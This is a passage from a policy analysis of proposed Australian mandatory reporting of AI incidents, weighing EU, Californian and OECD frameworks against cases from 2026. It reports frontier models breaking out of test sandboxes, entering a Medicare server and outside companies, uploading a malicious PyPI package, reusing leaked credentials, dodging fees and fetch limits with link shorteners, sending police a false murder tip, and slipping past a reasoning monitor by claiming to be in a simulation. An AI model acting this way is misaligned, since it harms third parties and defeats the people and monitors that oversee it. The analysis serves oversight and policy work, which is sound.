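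The Hugging Face case does not resolve the question. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in that attack, according to an OpenAI report that Andrš quotes, and OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. But a second OpenAI model took part, and the company may just have been cautious. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considered the attack reportable but warned that future incidents might not be.

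### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon have to take a formal position on models in testing. Constantin reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said on 9 October that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

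OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Euronews. Both had already volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. It asked about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that entered three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

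On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson, however, said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December and has not found that either company broke the law.

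The Medicare incident is not among the cases named in these reports. The Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, which fits the official's view that an effect on the EU market matters. An Australian victim would not help the Commission show such an effect.

The investigations may not settle much about incident reporting either. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is a separate duty. If the Commission succeeded on that theory, it would show that some Article 55 duties apply before release, and the reporting duty is in the same article. But it would not decide whether a breach that harms nobody is a serious incident, so OpenAI could still win on that point after losing the argument about unreleased models.

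### Would a foreign report have reached Australia?

A timely report to the EU or a US state might not have helped Australia. Article 55 reports go to EU and member-state authorities, and SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the bodies with which California may share reports.

Even if OpenAI had reported to Brussels on 17 August, Services Australia would have depended on someone in Brussels deciding to pass on the warning. Neither the Code nor the US state laws make a developer's report to the authorities count as notice to the organisation its model broke into. This is a strong argument for Australia to have its own duty, even if the EU's rules turn out to cover unreleased models.

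### Two versions of an Australian duty

Both versions of the duty are hypothetical, and either would apply to the Medicare incident only if it covered unreleased models. The government has not decided whether its version will cover them. This comparison assumes that it will, and that companies must report an incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, as they must for many incidents under Australia's critical infrastructure law.

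Under the first version, OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report. A company reports only if its model has injured someone, caused financial loss or exposed personal information, and the Medicare access caused no known injury or exposure. Services Australia did have to spend staff time testing and fixing the weakness, which a lawyer could call a financial loss. But if Parliament accepted this argument, almost every intrusion would count as harmful, and limiting reports to harmful incidents would have little effect.

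A harm-based duty might still have led to a notice if it covered suspected harm. OpenAI gave its assurance about patient records in September, after a review. If OpenAI could not yet rule out access to those records in mid-August, and had reasonable grounds for suspicion, it would have had to report by 15 August. That depends on what its engineers knew that week, which is not public. A company would also have an incentive to reach a reassuring conclusion before the deadline.

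Under the second version, a company must report misaligned behaviour whether or not anyone is harmed. The Medicare incident clearly qualifies, since OpenAI admits that the access was unauthorised. OpenAI could have disputed the definition only if the law also required the behaviour to be serious, and its argument would have been weak because the behaviour involved breaking into a government server.

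With a 72-hour limit, the notice would have been due on 15 August, as in the New York example. With a 12-hour limit, it would have been due by 13 August at the latest, 28 days before OpenAI's email.

The second version could also have covered the model's earlier failed attempt to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI would then have had something to report even if the model had not got into the Medicare portal.

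## Would mandatory reporting give the government the information it needs?

Mandatory reporting would probably bring the government many more incident reports than voluntary disclosure does. But companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and slow detection has caused most of the delay in recent cases. The government would also need staff who can tell when a company's account is wrong.

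### What the government could do with the reports

The most immediate use of incident reports is to warn victims. During a security test that was supposed to have no internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. According to Anthropic, fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The owners of those systems needed to know quickly so they could remove the package and change their passwords.

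Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. Another company might not be able to work out who owns each machine, and a national cyber security agency could then help or issue a general alert. Australia already has such an agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). It sent more than 4,400 warnings to Australian organisations in 2025–26, 80% more than in the previous year, according to *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026).

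Reports from several companies could also reveal a shared cause. All four hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each one a configuration error had left the internet connection open. If that partner also builds tests for other developers, each developer might see only its own incidents. A regulator with all the developers' reports could spot the shared partner if the reports name it.

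Disclosure by one company can also prompt others to look for incidents of their own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face attack had this effect at Anthropic. If companies report in confidence, however, their competitors will learn nothing unless the regulator passes on a warning.

### Evidence from other reporting systems

The EU and Californian rules for frontier models are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Older reporting systems suggest that making reporting mandatory greatly increases the number of reports, though there is less evidence that it reduces harm.

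Australia's data breach scheme offers the closest local comparison. Reporting was voluntary until February 2018. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, in its *Notifiable Data Breaches Scheme 12-month Insights Report* (2019), counted 964 notifications in the year from April 2018, 712% more than in the previous 12 months of voluntary reporting. Breaches may have become more common, but they are unlikely to have increased eightfold in a year, so many organisations had evidently not reported breaches when reporting was voluntary.

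AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet, so a legal duty should make them report more too. The increase would probably be smaller, because there are only a few frontier AI companies, and journalists and foreign regulators already watch them closely.

Danish aviation provides evidence on near misses. Air traffic controllers there were reluctant to report their own mistakes because they feared punishment and press coverage. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory, but also kept reports confidential and protected most people from penalties if they reported promptly. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government safety group.

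Denmark introduced the duty and the protections together, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. They do support the reviewers' idea of protecting people who disclose near misses. But an air traffic controller knows immediately when two aircraft come too close, while an AI company may need months to find a comparable near miss in its records. Protecting an individual who admits a mistake is also less risky than protecting a large company that may have neglected its controls.

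*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that US state breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The study used identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and relied on differences in when states adopted their laws.

That benefit is modest. Those laws required companies to notify consumers, who could then watch their bank accounts or freeze their credit, so the study is better evidence for warning the victims of an AI incident than for reporting confidentially to a regulator.

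Requiring organisations to report incidents doesn't guarantee that they will, even within government. Federal agencies are supposed to report significant cyber incidents to ASD. In a 2025 survey that 94% of federal entities answered, ASD found that reporting was inconsistent, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's cyber posture shows progress*. Agencies face no fines for failing to report, so a law with penalties might work better.

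*AI-driven threats and rising regulatory demands*, an article by the consultancy McGrathNicol, says that fewer business leaders have paid ransoms since Australia made them report such payments. This is weak evidence that the reporting rule caused the fall, since better backups or a change in criminals' tactics could also explain it.

### Incidents that nobody notices

On 18 July 2026 a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the website gave no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

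Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that, according to the police, the company told them about it on 7 October. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete.

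Going by the police's date, the delay lasted 81 days, and detection took 72 of them. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have produced a report by 1 October, only six days before the actual one. Anthropic waited for a review to finish, as OpenAI had in August, although the police could have checked the tip without knowing why the model wrote it.

A company can also miss an incident despite a thorough search. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 test logs missed a fourth hacking incident, from January 2026, because the company had not realised that some other tests had internet access. Staff found those records in August while preparing material for METR, which was about to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those without finding another incident as serious as the four.

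Better monitoring could have shortened these delays, since the test runs involved each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But a separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

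These cases strengthen the argument for a duty to monitor, but reporting can still be useful because everyone else may not know about an incident that one company finds late.

Incidents can also happen outside the developer's labs. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Australia's own AI Safety Institute is to test models under the new plan, so the bill should cover incidents that testers cause or discover. Otherwise a developer might have to report a break-in that occurred during its own testing, while a government tester could leave an identical one unreported.

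### How far voluntary disclosure goes

Anthropic published the police case and several others on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. No known rule required Anthropic to publish this much, and the report shows that a company can be fairly open about embarrassing mistakes.

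But Anthropic chose what to publish and when, and readers have to take its word that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Conrad Stosz, who formerly led the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now works at the AI oversight organisation Transluce, welcomed the disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

Other companies have been less forthcoming. During a security test in May, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into websites belonging to three real companies. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, notes that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. A legal duty to report would matter most in cases like this, where the company knows about an event but thinks it too minor to mention.

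### What a useful report contains

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published the most detailed international template, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The template has 29 items. Ten came from a pool of 88 in four existing databases and classification systems, and each of the ten appeared in at least three of the four. The other 19 were added to fill gaps.

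Only seven of the 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster". A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the framework covers near misses as well as actual harm.

The table applies some of the framework to the Medicare incident and adds two items that the OECD left out.

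| Information | OECD framework | Medicare incident |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Mandatory | A model got past access controls and ran commands on a server |
| Severity | Mandatory | Probably a hazard, since there was no known harm |
| Date of the incident | Optional | 19 June 2026 |
| Name and version of the AI system | Optional | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | Optional | The route in through the portal's public interface |
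| Date the company discovered it | No field | About 11 August |
| Whether the affected organisation knows | No field | Services Australia did not know until September |

The OECD wanted a form that anyone could fill in, including a member of the public who doesn't know which model was involved. A frontier AI company should be able to provide much more. An Australian form should make the dates and the model's version mandatory, and add the two missing items, because a regulator can't tell whether a notice is late without knowing when the company discovered the incident. The framework allows countries to add such requirements.

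*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also proposes standard contents for mandatory reports. It proposes that the same contents inform voluntary reports and reports from the public. That would help a regulator match a company's account with a victim's, or notice that a victim had reported something the company had not.

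What a report should contain also depends on the scheme's purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews the literature and identifies seven dimensions of such schemes, including the policy goal and who submits the reports. Emergency responders need the basic facts within hours, while researchers trying to prevent future incidents can wait months for a careful account of the cause. The Australian government has promised rapid notification, which suits emergency response, but has not said whether it also wants to collect lessons for the industry.

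### Too few reports or too many

"Misaligned behaviour" is vague enough for a cautious company to report almost everything and a reluctant one almost nothing. The events in Anthropic's October report show how hard it can be to apply:

- Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on outside servers. These cases resemble the Medicare incident and almost any sensible definition would include them.
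- Claude used access tokens it had found to reach data that a restriction or a fee was meant to protect. In one case it queried a US state agency's database "without paying the fee". A company might call this a billing problem, though it also involved getting round an access control.
- Claude sent the false tip to the police. Its instructions prohibited several things, such as creating accounts and entering personal data, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, so the company could argue in good faith that the instructions were at fault and the model was not misaligned.
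- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. One such event is trivial, but a sharp rise in them could be a warning that a new model is more willing to evade restrictions.

A definition based on observable actions would settle most of these cases. It could require urgent notice of unauthorised entry and of false information sent to the police or an emergency service. The link-shortening cases could go into a periodic summary with counts for each model, which would show the trend.

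Some disagreement would remain about borderline cases. The regulator could reduce it by publishing worked examples, as the Department of Home Affairs does for critical infrastructure, and updating them as companies report new kinds of behaviour.

### Reports that help attackers

An incident report may describe a working method for breaking into a computer system. Information Age reported that agencies took several Australian government websites offline for urgent repairs in October, after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. When many sites share the same software, a leaked report about one of them could help an attacker break into the others.

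Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations its models had affected, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at the organisations' request. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. This was reasonable in a public document, but it means outsiders cannot check the company's account.

Confidential reporting to government would largely solve this problem, because officials could receive the names and technical details while the public got a summary after the repairs. The government would have to store the reports securely and not use security as a reason to publish nothing. It withheld the rapid review's findings, which is not a promising precedent. It could publish a yearly count of incidents by type and company, which would give little help to an attacker.

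### Developers outside Australia

Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese and keep their records overseas. An Australian regulator could demand those records, but it would struggle to seize them if a company refused and could not easily send inspectors to a laboratory in California.

The government has more influence over companies that want Australian customers or permission to build data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic both cooperated with the parliamentary inquiry at a time of intense public attention, but the law will also have to work when the public is paying less attention.

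The government would have to rely on reports from victims and information from other governments to learn about incidents involving developers with no Australian business. That limits what the law can achieve, but it is a poor reason to exempt the companies that Australia can regulate.

### One incident, several reports

On top of Australia's overlapping duties, a single serious incident could require separate reports to the EU's AI Office, California and New York, each with its own form and deadline.

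Australian businesses already complain about duplicate cyber reports, and in its national cyber security strategy the Australian Government promised to simplify incident reporting. Another incompatible form would work against that promise.

Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a common format before they build their schemes, because changing the schemes afterwards would be costly. The EU and California have already built theirs, but Australia can still choose a form that matches the OECD's framework and includes the EU's more demanding questions.

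The government is also working towards common international reporting standards, but PM&C's terms of reference for the rapid review don't name a standard or set a date for reaching one.

A reporting form shared between countries would reduce the paperwork, but thresholds and deadlines would still differ. It would be practical for the regulator to accept a copy of a foreign report as the first notice, with a short supplement listing any Australian systems affected. Waiting for full international agreement could delay the Australian scheme for years.

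### Who would investigate

Anthropic found the investigative work difficult even though it had built the model, which supports the Australian Computer Society's concern about finding capable investigators.

In July Anthropic described its first three hacking incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September the company had changed its mind, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from different points in the PyPI incident, edited the evidence it saw and examined its internal activity. Clearer signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, but it stopped when given unambiguous proof. The researchers concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about possible harm.

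A regulator that had received only the July account might have recorded three configuration errors and closed the file. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly limited the early analysis. This supports requiring companies to file a full analysis later, but someone in government must also be able to question the first report.

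METR's agreement with Anthropic gives some idea of what a proper investigation needs. It runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR wide-ranging access to records and employees, who may share confidential information. An Australian investigation would need similar access, whether the regulator, the AI Safety Institute or an outside group carried it out.

The regulator would not need to examine every report this closely. A small team could sort notices and warn victims, leaving specialists to examine the few incidents that suggest a serious problem with a model. Even a few specialists may be hard to hire, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more.
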